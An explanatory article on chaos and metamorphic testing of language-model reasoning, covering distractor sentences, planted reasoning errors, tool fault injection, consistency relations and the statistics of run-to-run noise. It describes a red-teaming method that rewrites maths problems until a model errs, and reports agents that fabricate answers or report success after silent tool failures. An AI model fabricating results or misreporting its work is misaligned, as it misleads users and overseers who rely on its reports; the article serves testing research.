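# Chaos testing for AI reasoning: using adversarial and failure-path prompts to detect brittle or unstable reasoning

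## What chaos testing of AI reasoning is

Chaos testing of AI reasoning means deliberately disturbing a language model and checking whether its answer wrongly changes or wrongly stays the same. The disturbance might be an irrelevant sentence in the question, an error in the model's working, or a database that returns the wrong record. The name comes from chaos engineering, which Netflix engineers developed in the early 2010s to test large internet services.

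If the first two of twelve fair coin flips are heads, the probability of getting at least ten heads in total is 7/128, because the other ten flips must include at least eight heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, solved this problem correctly. When Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to the end of the problem, the model answered 7/32, four times the correct answer.

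Models newer than DeepSeek V3 have the same weakness. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long. Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered both versions. They got 58.7% of the clean problems right, and the added passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models.

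### Chaos engineering

Netflix runs on rented servers, and any of them can fail at any time. Its engineers designed the service to survive such failures, and they tested that design with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off working servers at random. It was in use by December 2010, when *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly* (2010) relayed a description of it by Netflix's John Ciancutti. Netflix (2011) compared it to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday to find out whether the spare holds air and whether you remember how to fit it. Chaos Monkey ran in business hours with engineers standing by, so that a server failing at 3 am on a Sunday would cause no trouble. Later programs included Latency Monkey, which slowed down traffic between services, and Chaos Gorilla, which simulated the loss of a whole zone of data centres.

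*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the habit into an experimental method. The engineer picks a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour (the "steady state"), predicts that it will hold, introduces a realistic fault for one group of users but not another, and compares the groups. Netflix's main measure was the number of videos that users start each second. To test whether viewers can do without the bookmark service, which records where each person stopped watching, engineers could choose a small percentage of users, split them in two, and make every bookmark request fail for one half. If the design is sound, the player starts those videos from the beginning, and both halves start about the same number of videos. If the numbers differ, the engineers have found a weakness before it causes an outage.

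Keeping the percentage small limits the harm that the experiment does to customers. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the field's public statement of method, includes this as a duty to "minimize blast radius". People outside the field tend to remember Chaos Monkey and forget the experimental method, but practitioners mostly remember the method. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of what practitioners write, found that the steady state, the hypothesis and the choice of real-world events came up most often.

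### From servers to language models

Each of these steps has a counterpart in a test of reasoning. Normal behaviour is how the model answers the unaltered question. The tester makes a variant, a copy of the question altered in one specified way, and predicts how its answer should relate to the original one. For the sentence about cats, the tester predicts the same answer. Limiting the damage is easy when the model is doing sums but takes more care when it can book flights or issue refunds. Testers then use simulated tools or label each tool response they alter, as *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does.

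The comparison can be cleaner than Netflix's because a tester can give the same model the same problem with and without the disturbance, whereas Netflix had to compare different people. The problem's difficulty and anything the model memorised about it in training therefore cancel out. Chaos engineers also prefer to experiment on the live system, because no test copy quite matches it. AI testers can do the same. Akimitsu called every model through a commercial gateway at its default settings, much as a paying customer would.

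The analogy is imperfect because a model's output varies even when nothing is wrong. Netflix's count of video starts covers so many viewers that it follows nearly the same curve every day, so engineers can spot an odd dip by eye. A single answer from a model is one random draw. The model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same question, but it often doesn't. In Akimitsu's pilot runs at temperature zero, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 changed its final answer on about one question in five, and OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the disturbance had any effect.

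A wrong answer can also look normal. When a server dies, requests fail and an alert goes off, but Akimitsu's models kept producing complete, orderly derivations. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage cut correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, yet the share of responses whose conclusion followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. The models used no more tokens and responded about 12% faster, so the usual monitoring dashboard would have shown a slight improvement.

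DZone, a trade site for software developers, carries an account of the same problem in ordinary use from Tyler Denk, chief executive of the newsletter company beehiiv. He describes a system that passed every load and failure test but later developed small inconsistencies in its reasoning, while its responses kept their usual structure. This is one anecdote, but it is consistent with the measurements. A chaos test of reasoning therefore has to check whether the answer is right, or at least whether it has the right relation to another answer, and not just whether the system responded.

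### Three places to disturb

The question itself is the easiest thing to alter, since anyone can edit its text. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys changes known to shift answers, including changes to the order of the facts, the framing, the length of the prompt, and whether the story is in the first or third person.

A tester can plant a mistake in a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, and see whether the model corrects the mistake or carries it through to the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes instructions for making such mistakes. In its example, Sara buys four apples at $2 each and two oranges at $3 each, so the correct total is $8 + $6 = $14. In the altered version, the two oranges cost $5 together and the total becomes $13, while every other step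 is unchanged. This test isn't possible with every model, because many now hide their reasoning. Akimitsu found that GPT-5.5 often returned a single word or number after several hundred tokens of reasoning that outsiders could not read or edit.

Chaos testing can also target the tools and information that a model relies on. An agent is a model that acts over several steps by calling tools such as databases, calculators or booking systems, and each call can go wrong. Fault injection means deliberately causing a specified error to observe the response. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that send each other messages, explains that this is useful because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Some faults produce an error message, but a silent fault returns a plausible wrong result without one, such as last week's price in place of today's. The agent may then finish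 its task and report success. According to a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), silent failures are the hardest kind to catch because they don't trigger an alert.

### Brittleness and instability

Brittleness and instability are different defects that can both make a model's answer change, and they are easy to confuse. Brittleness is a systematic change in the model's answers caused by an irrelevant change to the input. Instability is disagreement between its answers when the same input is run again.

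Two hypothetical models each answer the coin problem ten times without the sentence about cats and ten times with it. Model A answers 7/128 every time without the sentence and 7/32 every time with it, so it is brittle but stable. Model B answers 7/128 six times and 7/32 four times in each set of ten, so it is unstable, but this test shows no sign that it is brittle. A tester who asked each version only once could easily get the same pair of answers from both models and reach the same verdict on both.

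The remedies differ too. A majority vote would correct Model B most of the time but wouldn't help Model A, because all ten of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's alignment researchers report that combining several samples makes a model's errors less erratic, though they doubt that this is practical for agents whose actions cannot be undone.

Real models can have both defects. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent from run to run, but made models with no reasoning mode slightly more consistent, because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so the pattern needs confirming, but it is a good reason not to treat repeatability as a sign of sound reasoning.

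"Brittle" and "unstable" do not mean "wrong". In another problem from Rajeev and colleagues, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. DeepSeek V3's answer for Bob's weight changed from 171.43 to 160 after the hint "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" was added. The paper lists this among its successful attacks, but 160 is correct, because three times Jim's weight must equal three quarters of Bob's, so Jim weighs a quarter of what Bob does. The model went from a wrong answer to the right one, and a single pair of answers cannot show whether the hint or chance caused the change.

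### How it differs from benchmarks and red-teaming

An ordinary benchmark gives a model a fixed set of clean questions and reports one score. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brittlebench* that such scores can overestimate performance, because real users make typos and phrase things in their own way. Akimitsu points out that a model may reach a correct answer by working the problem through or by recalling a similar one, and that a single accuracy figure counts both together.

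Akimitsu found no link between a model's accuracy and its robustness. Across the thirty-eight models, the correlation between accuracy on clean problems and the damage done by the irrelevant passage was 0.00. Among the strongest models, the damage ranged from two to twenty-three points. Claude Sonnet 4 was affected least but had only average accuracy, while Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate and was also barely affected. A buyer therefore can't use accuracy alone to predict which models an irrelevant passage could disrupt.

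Red-teaming is closer in technique. It means attacking a model to make it do something harmful or forbidden, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Rajeev and colleagues adapted a red-teaming method in which one model keeps rewriting a request until the target model breaks its rules. Their version rewrites a maths problem until the target gets it wrong, with up to twenty attempts per problem. DeepSeek V3 got altered versions of 574 of the 1,618 problems wrong, and the stronger DeepSeek R1 also failed on 114 of those. When people then read the altered problems that R1 had got wrong, only 60% still meant the same as the originals.

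So far this is red-teaming on math problems, and it shows that a weakness exists. To measure how often that weakness causes errors, the researchers added three fixed sentences to 225 problems, ran everything repeatedly, and compared the errors with those R1 makes by chance. At least one of the three sentences misled R1 on 4.5% of problems, against a chance rate of 1.5%. Individually, the numerical hint doubled R1's error rate, and the sentence about cats left it unchanged. A red-teamer can stop at the first success, but a chaos tester has to measure the error rate with and without the disturbance.

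### A loose name

Few researchers call this work chaos testing, and people who use the phrase mean different things by it. A HackerNoon article for practitioners uses it for testing with edge cases, contradictory context and ambiguous queries. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, have language models run chaos experiments on ordinary software, so the model is the tester. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injects faults into the model's internal computation rather than its input or output text.

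Most of the evidence comes from research that doesn't use the term "chaos testing". Studies of robustness and prompt sensitivity test models on reworded and cluttered questions. Tests that deliberately break an agent's tools draw on fault injection, which began with hardware and operating systems decades before Chaos Monkey. A few projects, such as *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), explicitly model their agent tests on chaos engineering. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers often have no answer key and instead check that two related inputs produce outputs that are related in the expected way.

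## Fixing in advance what the answer should do

A tester with no answer key faces what software engineers call the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains why language models often lack one: the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. For example, nobody can mark a forecast for 2035 today. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that even where people could label the answers, failures may be so rare that finding them takes millions of questions.

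Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing answers with each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it with examples that include a program for finding the shortest route through a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from B to A must be as long as the shortest route from A to B. The tester can therefore run the program in both directions without knowing the shortest distance, and if the lengths differ, the program has a bug.

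This also works on systems that outperform their testers. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, so no human can say whether it has valued a position correctly. But in positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela on 200,000 such positions by rotating or mirroring them. In 0.6% of them, Leela's valuation moved by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

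Fluri and colleagues give the general rule: if the inputs satisfy some condition *P*, the true answers must satisfy some condition *Q*. When a model's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Such a rule is the expected relation, which software testers call a metamorphic relation. The tester has to set it before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why the change of wording mattered.

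### Four relations

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to question *x*, and let *x*′ be the variant.

The simplest relation is invariance, meaning *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) if *x*′ is a rewording of *x*. A model should assign the same probability to Cavendish bananas making up less than half of world banana exports by 2035 whether the question uses "fall below" or "drop under".

Under reversal, *x*′ asks the opposite of *x*, so a yes must become a no, and probabilities must satisfy *f*(*x*) + *f*(*x*′) = 1. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions such as the probability that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035, and then the probability that they will hold half or fewer. On 10.9% of 175 such pairs, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.2. The relation needs more care with moral questions, since "should not" isn't always the opposite of "should".

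A tester can predict the direction of a change when the variant adds a reason that counts only one way. If the reason favours a lower score, then *f*(*x*′) should be ≤ *f*(*x*), with equality allowed because the reason may be too weak to change the score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and checked that software that rates tone did not score them as more positive. Google's commercial service failed 34.6% of these tests, even with a tolerance of 0.1. In a legal version, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide bail for 1,560 suspects and then altered their criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first and granted it once the record was worse, which is a mistake under any view of who deserves bail.

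In a recovery relation, *x*′ is the same task with a fault injected, and the system must either reach the right result or report that it cannot. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) grades answers as correct, honest failure or fabricated, and only a fabricated answer breaks the relation. An agent's result is usually a state of affairs rather than a sentence, so Aayush Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* checks whether a flight is booked in the right name and ignores how the agent words its message.

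An honest report of failure sometimes has to count as a pass. Sachin Gupta (2026) notes in *AgentFaultBench* that stopping and reporting a denied permission may be appropriate even though the task fails. But if stopping always counted as a pass, an agent that gave up at the first timeout would pass every recovery test. The tester can prevent this by deciding beforehand which faults the agent should overcome. *ReliabilityBench* classes a timeout as recoverable, because a second attempt can succeed, and a suspended account as unrecoverable.

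### One word problem in five versions

An example problem is "A school is taking 58 pupils to a museum. Each minibus carries 12 pupils. How many minibuses does the school need, and are four enough?" Four minibuses carry 48 pupils and five carry 60, so four are not enough and the school needs five.

| Version | What the tester changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 5; no |
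| Invariance | "58 pupils are visiting a museum by minibus, with 12 pupils in each. What is the smallest number of minibuses that will do, and would four suffice?" | The same answers: 5; no |
| Reversal | The last question becomes "are four too few?" | The number stays the same and the no becomes a yes |
| Direction | 60 pupils instead of 58 | The number does not fall (it is in fact still 5) |
| Recovery | The model must look up the number of pupils in a database, and the first request times out | 5 and no after another attempt; if the database stays down, a statement that the number is unavailable |

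The tester can check invariance, reversal and direction without knowing that the answer is five. The direction check can also be stricter here, because twelve extra pupils fill exactly one more minibus. With 70 pupils, the number of minibuses must go up by one, whatever it was before.

### When the relation is wrong

Suppose the tester rewords the problem as "58 pupils are travelling in 12-seat minibuses". This can change the answer, because the driver may need one of the twelve seats. Each minibus then carries 11 pupils, and the school needs six minibuses. The test records a failure if the model answers six, even though that answer follows from a careful reading of the question.

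An added detail that is meant to be irrelevant can also change the correct answer. If the prompt adds that "eleven of the pupils live next door to the museum", a sensible reader might conclude that those pupils will walk. That leaves 47 pupils, and four minibuses are enough. Even the shortest-route test works only if the route is the same length in both directions, as Chen and colleagues noted. In a town with one-way streets, the return trip may be longer, and a correct program would then fail the test.

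These mistakes are common. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models. The answers broke the expected relation in 18% of tests. The researchers read more than 900 of these violations, and only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was a variant that changed the question too much or too little. In one case, a simulated spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile.

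Other false alarms came from the software that compared the answers. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I can correctly say "son" one time and "successor" the next, and the software may count these answers as a contradiction.

Rerunning a failed test does not reveal whether its variant is bad. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms that came from bad variants. This makes sense, because a garbled question is garbled in every run. A tester who kept only the failures that always recur would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the real faults.

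### Checking the variants

It is probably better to have people solve the variant without seeing the original than to show them both and ask whether they mean the same thing. A rater who works out the 12-seat version and gets six has found the problem with the driver's seat, which someone skimming the two texts side by side could easily miss.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant details to 1,000 short moral scenarios. Two experts checked a sample, and after 30 scenarios they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. That is reassuring, but even if all 30 scenarios were sound and representative, nearly a tenth of the full set could be faulty (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The experts could also agree and both be wrong, because two people with similar training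 can overlook the same ambiguity.

Raters sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models judge 216 runs in which an agent's tools had failed. When the judges sorted the runs into loose categories of behaviour, such as "retry loop" or "drift", they agreed on 67% of them, a kappa of 0.58. When they graded the same runs against a known answer, they agreed on 94%, a kappa of 0.91. Raters would probably also agree more often on whether a variant's answer is still five than on whether the variant means the same as the original.

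It is practical to have model judges check every variant, but they can share the weaknesses of the model under test. Kilov and colleagues avoided model judges because a model must notice what matters morally to judge whether another model does. Cho and colleagues accepted a similar risk when they had one of the three models they tested write many of the variants. A reasonable compromise is to let a model draft the variants and have people reject the bad ones, as Fluri and colleagues did with GPT-4's paraphrases. Brittlebench also includes checks on whether its altered questions keep their meaning.

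Human checking matters most when someone has searched for variants that the model gets wrong, because such a search also finds variants in which the question itself is faulty. Many of the altered maths problems that DeepSeek R1 got wrong were faulty.

### A test of seven models

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) reports a metamorphic test of what it calls reasoning agents. Seven open models each attempted 19 problems from mathematics, economics and the sciences. Each problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts in a different order, lengthened, shortened, framed as an academic exercise, framed as a business task, and with an added contrast to another scenario or a common misconception. The models used no tools, and each wrote one solution per version.

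The researchers scored each solution by how close its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, was to the embedding of a reference solution. They counted an answer as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score on the original problem. In the table, the number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Stable answers | Average change in score |
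|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| Hermes-4-70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes-4-405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1% | 0.107 |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile, but their numbers support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was much steadier than the smaller one on both measures, and the larger Hermes model had more stable answers but a bigger average change. The gap between the two Qwen3 models is 15 answers, out of 152 per model.

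The added contrast lowered every model's average score by 0.088 to 0.449. The researchers call this a universal weakness but admit that the contrast does not strictly preserve meaning. If the contrast changes a question's meaning, a changed answer doesn't violate invariance.

The design has deeper problems. Each model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wording from chance. The 1,024-token limit on answers may have cut off models that reason at length. The score also does not depend on whether the final answer is right. Two solutions to the minibus problem that differed only in saying "four" or "five" would have nearly the same embedding, and a correct solution could score lower than a wrong one because its wording was less familiar. The study is a useful catalogue of variants, but its ranking of the models deserves little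 weight.

Similarity scores also need a baseline. Kilov and colleagues, who used a different embedding, first compared each model's responses to unrelated scenarios. The average similarity ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models, so a score of 0.6 on their scale is no evidence that two responses have anything in common.

### Passing without being right

Using several relations catches a model that ignores the question. A model that always answers "7" passes every invariance test, and it passes the ordinary direction test because its answer never decreases. But it fails the stricter direction test, where 12 more pupils must add a minibus, and the reversal test, where the answer must change from yes to no.

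Checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another doesn't catch a model that is consistently wrong. Suppose a model always rounds down. It divides 58 pupils by 12 seats, gets 4.83, and says that the school needs four minibuses and that four are enough. It gives the same answers when the problem is reworded, and when asked whether four are too few, it says no. It says five for 60 pupils and five for 70. The answer for 70 is one more than for 58, as it should be with 12 more pupils, but five minibuses leave ten of the 70 without seats. When a database timeout interrupts the 58-pupil problem, the model tries again and answers four, as it did without the fault. It passes all of these checks and fails only when its answers are compared with the correct ones.

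Real models often pass with a wrong answer. Cho and colleagues also had answer keys for their questions, and in about 27% of all tests, or roughly a third of the passes, the relation held although the original answer was wrong. On open-ended questions, a model can pass by giving bland answers. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model producing the same generic response to everything would score as perfectly invariant.

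Passing one relation is also weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, large reversal errors fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but large disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The paraphrase test had only 104 questions, so that rise may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement carried over. To find out whether a model is right as well as consistent, a tester has to include some questions with known answers, though one would be enough to catch the model that rounds down.

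## Measuring ordinary variation before changing anything

A model's answer can change by chance, so a tester first has to measure how often it changes when the prompt stays the same.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Most of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, since an unusual early token can change the rest of the solution. Fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) makes the draws repeatable, and a temperature of zero removes them. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the arithmetic is a second source of variation, which a fixed seed does not remove.

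Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user can therefore get a different answer to the same prompt because the server is busier. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is the main cause of the variation, rather than parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume, because the same batch always produces the same output.

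These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. At temperature zero it wrote "know" the first time and "have" the second, and the two texts diverged from there. When Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Software that fixed the order of addition produced 1,000 identical responses, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds instead of 26.

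Long reasoning offers more chances for a near-tie between possible next tokens. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve hardware set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a mathematics competition exam, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with 1.71 points for an ordinary model of the same size. Both models used a common 16-bit number format, and switching to 32 bits removed the variation in both.

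### The noise floor

Suppose a model gives one of two answers, the right one with probability *p* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *p*, and its runs are independent. Two runs disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The noise floor is therefore

2*p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.9, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so a tester who ran an original and a harmless variant once each would see 18% of the answers change. This baseline rate is about 2% at *p* = 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 50% at *p* = 0.5.

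The tester has to rerun each item to calculate the floor, because overall accuracy isn't enough. A model that is right 90% of the time on every item has a floor of 18%, whereas a model that always solves the same 90% of items and always fails the rest has a floor of zero. If *k* of an item's *R* runs are right, then *k*(*R* − *k*) of the *R*(*R* − 1)/2 possible pairs of runs disagree. Eight right answers in ten runs, for example, give 16 disagreements in 45 pairs, or 36%. The floor is the average of these percentages over all items.

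In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary variation in a simulated clinical agent that assessed invented patients, ordered tests and prescribed drugs. They ran each of sixteen cases ten times with nothing changed, then compared six yes-or-no decisions across every pair of runs of the same case. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of the comparisons disagreed. The disagreement rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs agreed.

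The six models in the study had floors ranging from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors. At temperature zero, repeated runs no longer disagreed for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machine. For a model on a commercial service, runs still disagreed in just over 2% of comparisons, down from 10%. Testers can't assume that a floor measured for one model, task or setting applies to another.

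It is unwise to run every test at temperature zero just because ordinary variation is lower there. If customers use the model at a higher temperature, the test examines a system that they never see. Temperature zero also distorts the size of a variant's effect. If there are two possible answers, each a single token, a variant that lowers the probability of the right one from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the output, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it every time.

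Two runs give only a weak estimate of the noise floor. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) estimates a floor of 5.37% from two runs and acknowledges that a temporary service problem during one of them would have looked the same as an unstable model. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the runs of the original and the variant in random order, so that such a problem affects both.

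### Testing a variant against the floor

*MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for checking models that grade other models' work, reports how often a model changes its verdict on plain reruns and on variants that keep the meaning. In one of its tests, the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna were 2.3% and 6.0%. Subtracting the first rate from the second can badly understate the effect of the wording.

Let the model be right with probability *p* on the original and *q* on the variant. The expected flip rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals (*p* − *q*)² plus the average of the two versions' floors, which are the flip rates expected when each version is rerun unchanged. If a distraction lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8, the floors are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, and the flip rate is 26%, so a ten-point loss of accuracy adds only one point. The flip rate can also fall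 below the original's floor. If a rewording raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected flip rate is 44%, but the original's floor is 48%. A flip rate at or below the floor therefore doesn't prove that the wording has no effect.

The direction of the changes is more informative. In this invented example, a model answers 200 items once in their original form and once with an added distraction:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
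|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 130 | 30 |
| **Original wrong** | 14 | 26 |

Accuracy on 200 items falls from 80% to 72%, and 44 answers change between right and wrong, a flip rate of 22%. If a plain rerun changes 18%, the four-point difference in flip rate could easily be chance with so few items. But chance should change answers equally often in both directions, about 22 each way, and here 30 went from right to wrong and only 14 from wrong to right.

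McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split is. It ignores the 156 items on which the two results agree. If *b* items go from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the statistic, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets it out, is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Here the test statistic is 16²/44, or 5.8, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An exact version of the test treats the 44 changed items as fair coin flips. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 is 2.3%. This p-value is low enough for most researchers to conclude that the distraction did harm. The exact test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six changed items, because even if all five of five items change in the same direction, the p-value is 6.25%.

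Pairing makes this difference easier to detect. If the model had answered 200 items in their original form and a different 200 with the distraction, the same two accuracies would have given a p-value of about 6%.

McNemar's test can miss a variant that helps on some items and hurts on as many others. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) avoids this by recording, for each item, whether the variant changed the answer and whether a plain rerun did, then using McNemar's test to check whether the variant changed answers more often. This compares the variant directly with the noise floor, but because of the squared term it only works well for large effects.

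### How many items and runs

If 22% of answers change, as in the invented example, a tester needs about 270 items for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point fall in accuracy, and nearly 1,100 for the same chance of detecting a four-point fall.

Running each item several times also helps, up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. (Romanou and colleagues make a related split in *Brittlebench*, between the difficulty of the questions and sensitivity to their wording.) With *N* items and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average result is

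(data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*.

More runs reduce only the prediction noise, while more items also reduce the noise from sampling items. In the invented example, the eight-point fall has a 95% margin of error of 6.4 points. If the variant's own floor is also 18%, five runs of each version would cut the margin to 3.7 points, but no number of runs would get it below 2.5. Those five runs take 2,000 calls to the model. Using the same number of calls to run 1,000 items once in each version would give a margin of 2.9 points.

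New items are therefore better than reruns if the tester has them. Often the tester doesn't, because somebody has to write and check every one, whereas a rerun takes only computing time. Wang found that when comparing models, prediction noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of items, so averaging reruns can remove much of the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

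Repeated runs are essential for claims about a single item. If a model gets the original right in all ten runs, it has to fail at least five of ten runs of the variant for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Repeated runs of one item are related, so a tester who treats them as independent will be far too confident. The 8.7% floor came from 4,320 comparisons, which would imply a range of roughly 7.9% to 9.5% if they were all independent, but they covered only sixteen patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore used the bootstrap. They drew sixteen cases at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the floor, doing this 5,000 times, which gave a range of 5.6% to 11.7%. Their earlier trial with four cases had put the floor at 13.6%. Rewordings of one question also need to be resampled as a group, since a question that is hard for a model will probably be hard in every wording.

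### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who tries twenty harmless variants at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty variants the threshold falls to 0.25%, so the 2.3% result in the invented example is no longer significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most 5% × *k*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* results. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses this method for 330 tests of bias in models' decisions. Those tests assume a noise floor of at most 5%, which is risky when measured floors can exceed 20%. As a useful second baseline, the study also makes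 twenty random word substitutions in each text to check whether the model reacts to the particular change or to any change at all.

It also helps to choose the main comparison in advance. *FutureBench* (2026) names one McNemar test as primary and labels every other comparison exploratory.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency, and when. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

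error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Dividing variance by total error gives a measure called error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if all the error is scatter around a correct average.

In their coding measure, the variance is exactly half the noise floor. If a model's code passes a given check with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.7, the error of 0.30 consists of 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version of this split, but other versions gave similar results.

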